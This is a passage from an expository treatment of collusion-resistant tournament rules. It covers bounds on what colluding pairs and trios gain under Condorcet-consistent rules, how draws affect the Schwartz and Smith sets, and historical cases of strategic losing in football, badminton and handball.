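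|---|---|---|
| U | 2/10 | 2/3 |
| V | 3/10 | 2/3 |
| W | 2/10 | 0 |
| X | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Y | 2/10 | 1/2 |

The average is 29/60, so the trio gains 31/60. Losing W is fatal because X has beaten everyone else who remains.

To show that no tournament is worse, Dinev and Weinberg also look at the first match. Let g be the largest gain any trio can make with n teams, and suppose a trio that achieves it loses I matches to outsiders. If one of those I matches comes first, only two colluders remain, and a pair can gain at most 1/3. The three matches inside the trio contribute at most 7/3 between them. After any other match, the trio is intact and can gain at most g. With N possible first matches, this gives

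N × g ≤ 7/3 + I/3 + (N − 3 − I) × g,

so g is at most (I + 7)/(3(I + 3)). When I is 5 or more, this is at most 1/2. For smaller values of I, they checked each possible pattern of losses separately and found none above 31/60.

Mikšaník and colleagues reduced the limit for trios to 1/2 with SignificantOnly, one of the rules that limit pairs to 1/3. A team with exactly one loss and the team that beat it form a winning pair. A team with exactly two losses and the two teams that beat it form a winning trio. The rule requires at least six teams, and an undefeated team always wins. If no team is undefeated, the chances of winning are as follows.

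| Teams with few losses | Chances |
|---|---|
| Two or three teams have one loss | 1/3 for each of the three teams in winning pairs |
| One team has one loss | 1/3 for each team in the winning pair, 1/9 for any other team in a winning trio, and the remainder shared equally |
| No team has one loss, but some have two | 1/6 for each team in a winning trio, and the remainder shared equally |
| Every team has at least three losses | Equal chances for all teams |

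These chances never add up to more than 1, because few teams can belong to winning groups. Suppose no team has fewer than two losses and t teams have exactly two. Of their 2t losses, t(t − 1)/2 come from matches against each other, so at most 2t − t(t − 1)/2 other teams can have beaten them. The winning trios contain only these t teams and the teams that beat them, so they have at most 3t − t(t − 1)/2 members in total, which is never more than six.

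A trio that can create an undefeated team therefore already has a joint chance of at least 1/2, so it can gain no more than 1/2. If a fix leaves every team with at least two losses, no team has a chance above 1/6, so the trio ends with a joint chance of at most 1/2. Mikšaník and colleagues check one by one the remaining cases, where some team has exactly one loss after the fix.

The limit of 1/2 is exact for this rule. Suppose there are two circles of three teams, and each team in the first circle beats two teams in the second and loses to the third, with no two losing to the same team. All six teams belong to winning trios, so each has a 1/6 chance of winning. A winning trio therefore has a combined chance of 1/2, which it can raise to 1 by colluding.

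SignificantOnly shares a weakness with the lottery rule. If seven teams beat one another in a circle, so that each has three losses, an eighth team that lost to all of them still wins the title with probability 1/8.

### Larger groups and monotone rules

Mikšaník and colleagues also found a family of monotone rules that generalise the random knockout and have a limit below 1 for every group size. At each stage, d teams meet instead of two, and a team that beats all the others goes through. If no team does, the organisers pick one of the d at random.

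The analysis covers groups of up to d colluders. The final brings together the winners of d equal sections of the bracket. With k colluders, the draw puts them all in different sections with probability at least d(d − 1)…(d − k + 1)/d^k, and they can then meet only in the final. Fixing matches there can help them only if at least two of them reach it. In that case, the random pick would already have chosen one of them with probability at least 2/d, so collusion raises their joint chance of winning by at most 1 − 2/d. If any two share a section, the proof assumes the largest possible gain, 1.

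For trios, the best choice is d = 5, which gives a limit of 0.808. This is much worse than SignificantOnly's, and the limits approach 1 as the group grows. Mikšaník and colleagues suspect that these limits are too pessimistic, but they conjecture that no rule in the family can achieve less than 227/420, or about 0.54.

The table compares the minimum gain for any Condorcet-consistent rule with the best limits that researchers have proved.

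| Size of group | Minimum gain | Best limit, monotone rules | Best limit, any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Up to 3 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Up to 4 | 3/7 | 0.897 | 2/3 |
| Up to 5 | 4/9 | 0.936 | 2/3 |
| Any size | Slightly above 1/2 | None below 1 | 2/3 |

The gap for trios may be the easiest to close. Mikšaník and colleagues proved that a good rule for a small field can be extended to larger ones. The organisers randomly divide the teams into sections, one for each place in the small rule, then choose a random member of each section's top cycle and apply the small rule to these finalists. With 25 sections, the probability that any of three colluders share a section is at most 4/25. If all three are in different sections, they cannot affect who reaches the final. So if a rule for 25 teams always chose from the top cycle and limited a trio's gain to 2/5, the extended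 rule would limit it to at most 0.496 in any larger field.

In September 2026, Ding and colleagues still described larger groups as an open question. Their conversion between the measures gives any rule that works for selfishness λ an additive bound of at most λ/(1 + λ). A Condorcet-consistent rule that worked for λ = 1 against every group would therefore limit every group's gain to 1/2, which is impossible. Pennock and colleagues may be right that some rule works for λ = 1 against pairs, but no Condorcet-consistent rule can do so against groups of every size.

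### When the size of the group matters

The top cycle rule resists manipulation in the Pareto sense by groups of any size, so the number of colluders does not matter if teams are completely selfish. If they share the prize, two colluders are enough to exploit the rule. Which rule is safer against a large group therefore depends more on how its members split the prize than on the group's size.

Schvartzman and colleagues find it hard to imagine 939 teams manipulating a real tournament, and regard their results as mainly theoretical. Large conspiracies are harder to keep secret, and each extra member adds little to the minimum gain. Trios are more plausible, since one sponsor or country can easily have three entrants. If the title is worth 300,000, some trio can gain at least 120,000 on average under any Condorcet-consistent rule, while no trio can gain more than 150,000 on average under SignificantOnly.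 A better Condorcet-consistent rule could therefore reduce a trio's worst-case gain by at most 30,000.

Large groups are easier to form when entering takes almost no effort. Dinev and Weinberg consider a vote that compares proposals in pairs, where someone submits many near-identical versions of one proposal. They prove that under Death Match the copies gain nothing by fixing the comparisons among themselves. Their joint chance of winning also falls towards zero as the number of copies grows, unless the original was undefeated. This happens because rivals that lose to the copies soon meet one and are eliminated, leaving the copies to face rivals that beat them.

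In the circle of X, Y and Z, for example, X has a 1/3 chance of winning under Death Match. If X enters ten copies of itself, their joint chance is only 5/33, or about 0.15. Under the top cycle rule, their joint chance would be 5/6, because all ten copies would be in the top cycle with Y and Z.

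## What draws do to the Schwartz set's protection

The theorems on collusion assume that every match has a winner. Ding and colleagues list extensions of the model to uncertain results and several prizes, but not to draws. The results below on colluding teams are therefore derived from the definitions and are not published theorems.

Draws give teams more ways to manipulate. A team that would win can deliberately draw or lose, and a team that would draw can lose. Two colluding teams can therefore arrange any of the three results in their match.

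Draws also separate the Schwartz set from the Smith set, so the top cycle rule splits into two. The Schwartz rule picks uniformly at random from the Schwartz set, and the Smith rule does the same with the Smith set.

### A favour that costs nothing

In the earlier example, z beats y, y beats x, and x draws with z. The Schwartz set is z alone, so z is certain to win. If y lets x win their match, nobody beats x, so the Schwartz set becomes x and z, and x's chance rises from 0 to 1/2. y loses nothing by this, because it already had no chance. The Schwartz rule is therefore not Pareto non-manipulable once draws are possible, even for pairs.

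Under the Smith rule, all three teams start with a 1/3 chance. If y lets x win their match, x and z have both beaten y, so the Smith set shrinks to x and z. This lowers y's chance from 1/3 to 0 and the joint chance of x and y from 2/3 to 1/2.

The draw between x and z lets y help x without giving up any chance of winning, because y is outside the Schwartz set and is the only team keeping x out of it. If z had beaten x, y could not help, because x would still have a loss to z. If x had beaten z, the three teams would form a circle and y would have its own 1/3 chance of winning to protect.

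The example also shows that the Schwartz set, unlike the top cycle, can change when only the results among excluded teams change. A related defect, which Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein point out in *Extending Tournament Solutions* (2014), is that removing excluded teams can change the set. In the example, y could help x by withdrawing, because only the draw between x and z would remain and both would be in the set.

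### An agreed draw instead of a defeat

In a circle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each team has a 1/3 chance of winning under either the Schwartz rule or the Smith rule. If c agrees to draw with a instead of beating it, a is unbeaten and becomes the only member of the Schwartz set, so a wins under the Schwartz rule. The Smith set still contains all three teams, because a has not beaten c. Under the Smith rule, c would have to lose to a to make a the champion.

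| Honest results | Fix | Schwartz rule | Smith rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| z beats y, y beats x, x and z draw | y draws with x | x: 0 → 1/2, y: 0 → 0 | No change |
| z beats y, y beats x, x and z draw | y loses to x | x: 0 → 1/2, y: 0 → 0 | x: 1/3 → 1/2, y: 1/3 → 0 |
| a beats b, b beats c, c beats a | c draws with a | a: 1/3 → 1, c: 1/3 → 0 | No change |
| a beats b, b beats c, c beats a | c loses to a | a: 1/3 → 1, c: 1/3 → 0 | a: 1/3 → 1, c: 1/3 → 0 |

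In the eight-team superman-kryptonite tournament, team 8 can make team 1 champion under the Schwartz rule by drawing with it, which raises the pair's joint chance of winning by 3/4. Under the Smith rule, a draw leaves all eight teams in the Smith set.

The Smith rule has the opposite weakness, since a draw is enough to let an outsider into the set. In the five-team example, if A draws with E, the Smith set grows from four teams to five. E's chance rises from 0 to 1/5, while A's falls from 1/4 to 1/5. Under the Schwartz rule, this draw has no effect, and E would have to win to enter the set. But A lowers its own chance by helping E under the Smith rule, whereas y loses nothing by helping another team under the Schwartz rule.

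A draw is probably easier to arrange than a defeat, because neither team has to be seen losing. An arranged draw is also hard to detect from the result. When Austria met Algeria at the 2026 World Cup, a draw was enough to send both through, according to Xinhua's match report, *Austria, Algeria advance to round of 32 after 3-3 thriller, Iran out* (2026). If either team had won, Iran would have taken the other's place. The match finished 3–3, the kind of result colluders would have chosen. But according to GDN Online, Algeria's captain scored what he thought was the winner deep in added time, before Austria equalised in the 96th minute, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement.

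### Changing the odds does not help

When draws are possible, a rule that always chooses from the Schwartz set cannot meet the Pareto standard, however it divides the odds among the set's members. Without draws, replacing equal odds with a better division cut a pair's largest gain from almost 1 to 1/3.

When x and z have both beaten y and drawn with each other, the rule must choose x or z, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/2 or more. Suppose it is x. If the honest results were instead that z beat y, y beat x, and x and z drew, the rule would have to choose z. By deliberately losing to x, y would raise x's chance from 0 to at least 1/2, while its own chance would stay at 0. If it is z, the same argument works with x and z exchanged.

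Larger groups can gain more. Suppose k teams all draw with one another, and another team, y, loses to one of them, the leader, and beats the rest. The leader is then the only member of the Schwartz set, so a rule that always picks its winner from that set must choose the leader. If y instead loses to all k teams, they are all unbeaten and all belong to the set. These results are the same whichever team was the leader, and the k teams' chances of winning add up to 1, so at least one of them has a chance of at most 1/k. When that team is the leader, y and the other k − 1 teams raise their joint chance of winning from 0 to at least 1 − 1/k.

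| Colluders | Minimum gain under any rule that chooses from the Schwartz set, with draws | Best proved limit for Condorcet-consistent rules, without draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Any number | Approaches 1 | 2/3 |

Every colluder in these examples starts with no chance of the title, so even completely selfish teams would have no reason to refuse.

### Why the Smith rule keeps its protection

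The proof that the top cycle rule is Pareto non-manipulable also works for the Smith rule with draws. Its main step is that a group cannot push a rival out of the set without also pushing out one of its own members. That step relies on members of a dominating set beating every outsider, and does not assume that a team which fails to win must lose. The rest of the proof only compares the size of the set before and after the manipulation, so draws do not affect it.

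The Smith rule is also monotone, and the earlier proof needs only one addition. If a team in the Smith set settles for a draw and stays in the set, its opponent is in the new set too, because members beat every outsider. The main step of the proof then shows that no other team has dropped out, so the team's chance has not risen.

A paper by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein also supports this conclusion. They extend any method of choosing from a tournament to events with draws by replacing the draws with wins in every possible way and collecting all the teams chosen in at least one case. Applied to the top cycle, this gives the Smith set. In the example with x, y and z, the top cycle is z alone if z wins the drawn match, and all three teams if x wins it. Brandt and colleagues prove that the extended method is monotonic if the original is, and independent of unchosen alternatives if the original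 is.

### The Schwartz rule still deters a lone team

The Schwartz rule remains monotone with draws, so a team can manipulate it only by helping someone else. The proof uses chains of wins. *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) describes the Schwartz set as a union of groups in which every member has a chain of wins to every other member and no member loses to an outsider.

Suppose team i does worse than it could against team j. This can only remove i's win over j or give j a win over i. The shortest chain of wins from any other team to i includes no win by i, so every team that had a chain to i still has one. The shortest chain of wins from i to any other team includes no win over i, so i can't reach any team it couldn't reach before.

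- **If i was outside the Schwartz set**, some team had a chain to i but i had none back. That is still true, so i stays out.
- **If i was inside and drops out**, its chance falls to zero.
- **If i was inside and stays in**, the teams in its own group still have chains to i. Since i is still in the set, it has chains back to them, so they are in the set too. The other groups lose no member, because i had not beaten any of their teams and the change gives none of them a new defeat. The set is at least as large as before, and i's chance is no higher.

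### What the narrower set offers in return

The Smith rule's protection has a drawback. If z beats y, y beats x, and x draws with z, then only z is unbeaten. The Smith rule still gives y and z the same chance of winning the tournament, while the Schwartz rule makes z the winner.

With three teams there are 27 possible tables of results. The Schwartz set has a single member in 15 of them. The Smith set has a single member in only 9, those where one team beats both others. The other six tables are the example with x, y and z, under each of the six ways of assigning those names to the teams. In each of these six, the team in the middle can give half of the title to another team without losing anything itself.

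The Schwartz set can be much smaller than the Smith set even when draws are rare. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives an example from 2011, when members of the Pirate Party chose their leading candidate for the Berlin state election. There were seven candidates and 106 valid ballots, and two of the 21 pairwise comparisons were ties. The Schwartz set had three members, who beat one another in a cycle and won 11 of their 12 comparisons with the other four candidates. The twelfth was a tie, which brought all four into the Smith set.

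An unbeaten team always belongs to the Schwartz set, and it is the only member if it also has a chain of wins to every other team. A team can be the only unbeaten one and still share the Schwartz set with others. If a, b and c beat one another in a circle and a fourth team draws with all three, the Schwartz set contains all four. With three points for a win and one for a draw, the unbeaten team would finish last with 3 points, while the others would have 4 each.

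For elections, *Split Cycle* (2020) treats choosing from the Schwartz set as a stronger requirement than choosing from the Smith set. Brandt and Lederer, however, leave the Schwartz set out of their study of the top cycle because it violates what they regard as mild conditions on consistency and honest voting. They are concerned with voters who misreport their preferences, but draws also make the Schwartz set vulnerable to manipulation by contestants.

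### Breaking draws by lot

An organiser of a football league or chess event can avoid choosing between these two rules by tossing a coin for each drawn match. The resulting table has no draws, so any earlier rule applies to it. A team that beats everyone is still certain to win.

Any additive bound α still holds after this change, for groups of every size. However a group arranges its own matches, its joint chance of winning is an average over tables without draws. If the tosses for all other matches are held fixed, these tables differ only in the group's own matches, so the group's joint chances in any two of them differ by at most α. The averages therefore differ by at most α. For pairs, a monotone rule also keeps its selfishness bound λ, because turning a win into a draw instead of a loss halves both the partner's gain and the thrower's loss.

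Death Match, for example, still limits a pair's gain to 1/3 and always chooses from the Smith set. In the example with x, y and z, it gives z a 2/3 chance of the title, because z is certain to win if the toss makes it undefeated and has a 1/3 chance if the toss creates a circle. If y throws its match to x, the pair's joint chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and y gives up its own 1/6 chance.

If draws are settled by coin toss, an unbeaten team may lose the title by chance, and the risk grows with the number of draws. An unbeaten team with ten draws has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning every toss, which would guarantee it the title. Organisers could use shoot-outs instead, which remove draws and reward skill, but teams could lose a shoot-out on purpose.

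### What a wider theory would have to define

A theory of collusion with draws must first define which team should win the title with certainty. If only a team that beats every other team qualifies, coin tosses can still provide the old guarantees. If a team that is the only one unbeaten also qualifies, the Pareto standard cannot be met even with three teams, by the argument about x, y and z. The theory must also count an agreed draw as a manipulation and specify how to treat several unbeaten teams that have only drawn with one another.

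Unplayed matches raise a similar problem. Ding and colleagues observe that events in which some pairs never meet are more common than full round robins and would need adapted definitions of Condorcet consistency. Counting an unplayed match as a draw does not work well. In a four-team knockout where a beats b, c beats d, and a beats c in the final, the Schwartz set contains only a, while the Smith set contains all four teams, including b and d, which each lost their only match.

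A missing result is better understood as unknown. On that reading, the Smith set in Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein's construction contains every team that could still be in the top cycle after the remaining matches. Being in this set is therefore a weaker claim to the title than being in the top cycle of a full round robin. A theory would also have to specify whether colluders can influence which matches take place, since a team can protect a partner's record by avoiding an opponent, without losing to anyone.

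## Uncertain results, several prizes and events played in stages

The bounds on collusion so far assume that teams know how every other match will end, that only the title has any value, and that the whole event is a single round robin. Few real events meet all three conditions. Collusion is less profitable when results are uncertain, but additional prizes and multiple stages give teams reasons to lose that have little to do with whether any team is undefeated.

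### Results that nobody knows in advance

If the win probabilities for each match are known and a group agrees on a fix before play starts, the group's joint chance of winning the title is an average over all possible results tables.

Uncertainty of this kind cannot raise a rule's additive bound α, for the same reason that settling draws by lot cannot. For any set of results, fixing the matches within the group raises its joint chance of winning by at most α, so the average gain is also at most α. This holds even if results are correlated, as when an injury weakens a team in all its matches.

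Uncertainty about results can reduce or eliminate what two partners gain by fixing their match. Suppose every match is a coin toss and the rule ignores players' names. The partners then have the same joint chance of winning the tournament whichever of them wins their match, because swapping their names turns one case into the other. They therefore gain nothing by fixing the match before any results are in.

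Ding and Weinberg studied the cases between these extremes, assuming that matches are independent and that no team has more than a 1/2 + ε chance of beating any other. At ε = 0 every match is a coin toss, and at ε = 1/2 a result can be certain. Under both Death Match and the random knockout, no pair can gain more than ε/3 + 2ε²/3, and no Condorcet-consistent rule has a smaller maximum gain.

| Strongest favourite's chance in any match | ε | Largest gain for a pair |
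|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.093 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.240 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.333 |

In the last row, ε/3 and 2ε²/3 are both 1/6, so they add up to the familiar 1/3. If the title is worth 300,000 and no favourite has more than a 70 per cent chance of winning a match, a pair's gain is worth at most 28,000 instead of 100,000.

The formula is the product of 1/3, 1/2 + ε and 2ε. The probability that the pair meets while the result still matters is at most 1/3. The fix changes the winner only if the thrower would have won, which has probability at most 1/2 + ε. The factor 2ε limits how much better one partner can do than the other afterwards. Whichever partner advances faces the same m opponents and beats them all with probability between (1/2 − ε)^m and (1/2 + ε)^m. The difference between these bounds is 2ε when m is 1 or 2 and smaller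 when m is larger.

The three-team circle again shows that no rule can do better. Let X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X, each with probability 0.7. If the rule treats the teams alike, X and Y together have a 2/3 chance of winning. Suppose X throws its match to Y. Then Y is undefeated with probability 0.7, and the three teams form a circle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, in which case X and Y again have a 2/3 chance. Their total chance is now 0.76, a gain of 0.093. A rule that favoured one team would only shift the gains between pairs, because the three pairs' gains always add up to the same amount.

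These smaller bounds are less reassuring than they look, for two reasons. The most uneven match sets ε for the whole field, so one match with a 95 per cent favourite raises the limit to 0.285. Uncertainty also shrinks as a round robin goes on, and two partners who meet on the last day may know every other result, which brings back the worst case. A knockout played round by round is better here because later matches are still uncertain when the partners meet.

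### Prizes below first place

In a league, finishing fourth may bring entry to a richer competition and finishing eighteenth may bring relegation. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (Dale, Fielding and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies rules that rank all n teams. The team in place i receives a prize pᵢ, no prize is larger than the prize for the place above, and colluders care about their total expected winnings. The earlier model is the special case where the first prize is 1 and every other prize is 0.

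Their rule extends King of the Hill. It draws a team at random, ranks the teams that beat it above and the teams it beat below, then repeats this within each group. An undefeated team always finishes first, and a team never finishes below one that it covers.

If all prizes lie between 0 and 1, no pair can gain more than 1/3 by fixing its match. As with King of the Hill, the fix can help only if the rule draws the team that throws the match before its partner and every splitter, which has probability at most 1/3. The gain is then at most the difference between the first and last prizes, which is at most 1. If no splitter is left in the pair's group, the match cannot affect the pair's total.

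No Condorcet-consistent rule can keep the gain from manipulation below 1/3 for every set of prizes, because winner-takes-all is one such set. But Dale and colleagues prove that when prizes fall in equal steps from 1 to 0, no group of any size can gain by fixing matches among its members, even if it also throws matches to outsiders.

This is because a team's average place under this rule is exactly n minus its number of wins. Dale and colleagues prove this by induction, but circles of three give a shorter explanation. Team u can finish below a team x that it beat only if the rule draws a third team w that lost to x and beat u. These three teams form a circle, and while they are together, the rule is equally likely to draw any of them first. If it draws w, u drops below x, which it beat. If it draws x, u rises above w, which beat it. If it draws u, both of u's results stand. The drops and rises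 cancel on average, so a team's average place depends only on its number of wins, and a group cannot change its total number of wins by fixing matches between its members.

With eight teams and prizes of 70,000, 60,000 and so on down to nothing, each win is worth 10,000 on average, as under the win-share rule. Unlike that rule, this one also determines a champion, and an undefeated team always wins the title.

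But a title usually brings fame or sponsorship on top of its evenly spaced prize. If those extras are worth 30,000, a pair can gain at most a third of that, or 10,000, because the evenly spaced part of the prizes adds nothing to the possible gain. Dale and colleagues give a more general limit. If every prize is within d of the even scale, k colluders can gain at most 2kd. For pairs, this is tighter than the 1/3 limit only if d is below 1/12.

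### Two places for three teams

West Germany's match against Austria at the 1982 World Cup had two equal prizes, because the top two teams in the group advanced. Algeria had beaten West Germany 2–1 and Austria had beaten Algeria 2–0, so West Germany's 1–0 win over Austria completed the cycle that appears throughout the theory. All three teams beat Chile.

Goal difference separated West Germany, Austria and Algeria. Algeria had played its last match the day before, so the other two teams knew that a West German win by one or two goals would put them both through. A 4–0 win would have eliminated Austria and put Algeria through, and a draw would have eliminated West Germany. After West Germany's early goal, neither side had anything to gain by attacking, so even completely selfish teams would have accepted that result.

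The standard model cannot represent this manipulation, because its table records only that West Germany beat Austria. Condorcet consistency does not apply either, because no team in the group was undefeated and the requirement concerns first place, not second.

Football groups play their last matches simultaneously so that two teams cannot know in advance the exact score they both need, but a team may still prefer second place to first. The University of Groningen (2014) presented the work of its researcher Marc Pauly as evidence that groups remain open to manipulation under this rule.

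### Losing to get an easier opponent

The women's doubles in badminton at the 2012 Olympics had 16 pairs in four groups, and two pairs from each group advanced to a knockout. Earlier Olympic badminton tournaments had been knockouts throughout, and Badzine's *Round Robin, a cycle of controversies?* notes that a plain knockout never rewards losing.

A Danish pair beat Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei of China, who were ranked second in the world. According to Slate (2012), the winner of a later match between another Chinese pair and a South Korean pair was then likely to face Tian and Zhao, while the loser would have an easier route to the final. Both pairs had already qualified, and both tried to lose. Another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair did the same. Officials disqualified all eight players, though Gill (2012), in *Badminton scandal*, blamed the format rather than the players.

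This was a failure of monotonicity rather than collusion, as neither side wanted to help the other. For example, the format can produce such a failure with two groups of three and semi-finals between each group's winner and the other group's runner-up.

- In the first group, t beats r, and both beat the third team.
- In the second group, d beats s, and both beat the third team.
- Across the groups, s beats t, t beats d, and r beats s.

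If t plays honestly, it wins its group and loses to s in the semi-final. If it throws its match to r, it finishes second in the group and beats d in one semi-final, while r beats s in the other. t then beats r in the final. Throwing the group match raises t's chance of the title from 0 to 1.

Yet this format is Condorcet-consistent, because a team that beats everyone wins its group and both knockout matches. It also always chooses a winner from the top cycle if teams that meet twice get the same result both times. Members of the top cycle beat all outsiders, so any group that contains a member is won by a member, and after that members can lose only to each other. Neither requirement protects against the manipulation in London.

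Pauly (2014) proved in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?* that when the first two teams in a round-robin group both advance, no method satisfying several reasonable conditions can rule out a team improving its prospects by losing. Incentives to lose can arise even within a group. Krumer, Megidish and Sela model four equal players competing for two identical prizes, where effort lowers a player's payoff, and find that after some first-round results a player does better by losing in the second round.

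### More than one route to qualification

In those cases a team improves its prospects by losing, but it still has to win later matches. Sometimes a loss brings the prize directly. *Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) gives an example with two leagues, each sending its winner to an international competition. If one team wins both leagues, the spare place goes to the runner-up in the first league.

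Suppose A has won the first league, with B second. A and C are competing for the second league, and B plays A in the last match. If B wins, C takes the second league and B gets nothing. If B loses, A wins both leagues and B gets the spare place.

Dagaev and Sonin prove that when the same four or more teams play in at least two round-robin leagues, with fewer places than teams, every method of reallocating places allows results under which some team can qualify only by losing. This is true even though each league's own ranking never rewards a loss. A single round robin with such a ranking does not have this problem.

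In countries that combine a league with a knockout cup, as most in Europe do, the remedy is to give every spare place in European competitions to the next team in the league. In the 2011–12 season, Russia sometimes gave it to the losing cup finalist. Before the last round, it was possible that Dynamo would win the cup and that Lokomotiv Moscow would finish sixth whatever its result against Spartak. In that case, a win or draw for Lokomotiv would have kept Dynamo in second place and sent the losing finalist, Rubin, to the Europa League. A defeat would have lifted Spartak above Dynamo and given the place to Lokomotiv instead. The situation never arose, because Rubin won the cup.

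Comparing teams from different groups causes similar trouble. In European qualifying for the 2014 World Cup, the ranking of second-placed teams ignored their matches against the bottom team in a group of six. A team sure of second place could therefore want to lose to the bottom team, which it had already beaten, if the loss lifted that team above one it had only drawn with.

László Csató has found such flaws in qualifying for the European football championship too, including a case in which both teams should avoid winning. *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?* (Csató, 2022) examines events where teams take some group results into the next stage. At the 2014 European handball championship, Poland would keep its two points from beating Russia only if Russia also qualified, but a Polish win by more than three goals could have sent Serbia through instead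 of Russia.

Poland led 23–18 after 52 minutes and won 24–22. Serbia lost its match and was eliminated. The score is consistent with Poland's incentive to win narrowly, but leads often shrink late in a match, so it is weak evidence that Poland acted on that incentive. Playing the two matches at the same time would not have removed the incentive, because a narrow win was at least as good for Poland as a larger one whatever Serbia did. Csató proposes that teams carry over half of all their points, including those won against eliminated teams. In his simulations, this removes the incentive with almost no effect on how well the event identifies the best team.

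### The 2026 World Cup

The 2026 World Cup had 48 teams in 12 groups. The top two in each group advanced with the eight best third-placed teams, which brought back the problem of comparing teams across groups. Groups finished on different days, so teams in the last groups knew what a third-placed team needed, even though the final matches within each group were simultaneous. Austria and Algeria were in one of the last groups, and their 3–3 draw eliminated Iran. Nee (2026), in *Scotland is a victim of a hidden unfair advantage*, argued that expanding the tournament had compromised the competition, and gave Scotland, South Korea and Senegal as examples.

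FIFA also changed how it separates teams level on points, putting results between those teams ahead of overall goal difference. Nee (2026) criticised the effect on the group stage in *The World Cup’s head-to-head tiebreaker has taken the sting out*. A team can now be sure of first place earlier, since a rival it has beaten can no longer overtake it by drawing level on points. A team with nothing to play for is easier to persuade to lose. The change would not have prevented the 1982 result. In matches among the three level teams, Austria had a goal difference of +1, West Germany 0 and Algeria −1, so the same two teams would have gone through.

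### Telling the causes apart

Condorcet consistency creates one particular temptation, because it lets a team make a partner champion by losing to it and so giving it a perfect record. None of the incidents above involved this.

| Case | What created the incentive | Did it need a partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-team circle | An undefeated team must win the title | Yes |
| World Cup, 1982 | Two equal places and goal difference | Yes |
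| Olympic badminton, 2012 | The next opponent depended on group position | No |
| Russian league, 2012 | A spare place could move between competitions | No |
| European handball, 2014 | Only some results counted in the next stage | No |

A few scandals don't show how common each type is, because blatant cases attract attention and a quiet favour between teammates may not. It is better to use Duggan and Levitt's method for sumo and look for an excess of convenient results in matches where there is an incentive to produce them.

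If Condorcet consistency matters in practice, unbeaten leaders in title races should do better in their last matches against teams that share their sponsor, club or country than against equally strong teams with no such connection. This advantage should be smaller where an unbeaten record does not guarantee the title, and it should grow with the value of the title.

If the format matters more, the excess should appear in matches with places or opponents at stake, whether or not the teams have any connection. Researchers could compare final group matches in which a draw qualifies both teams with similar matches in which it does not. Changes of format, such as badminton's move from a pure knockout to groups in 2012 or the expansion of football's World Cup, would be especially informative because the same teams then face different incentives. Researchers would also need betting records to exclude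 matches that players threw for gambling profits.
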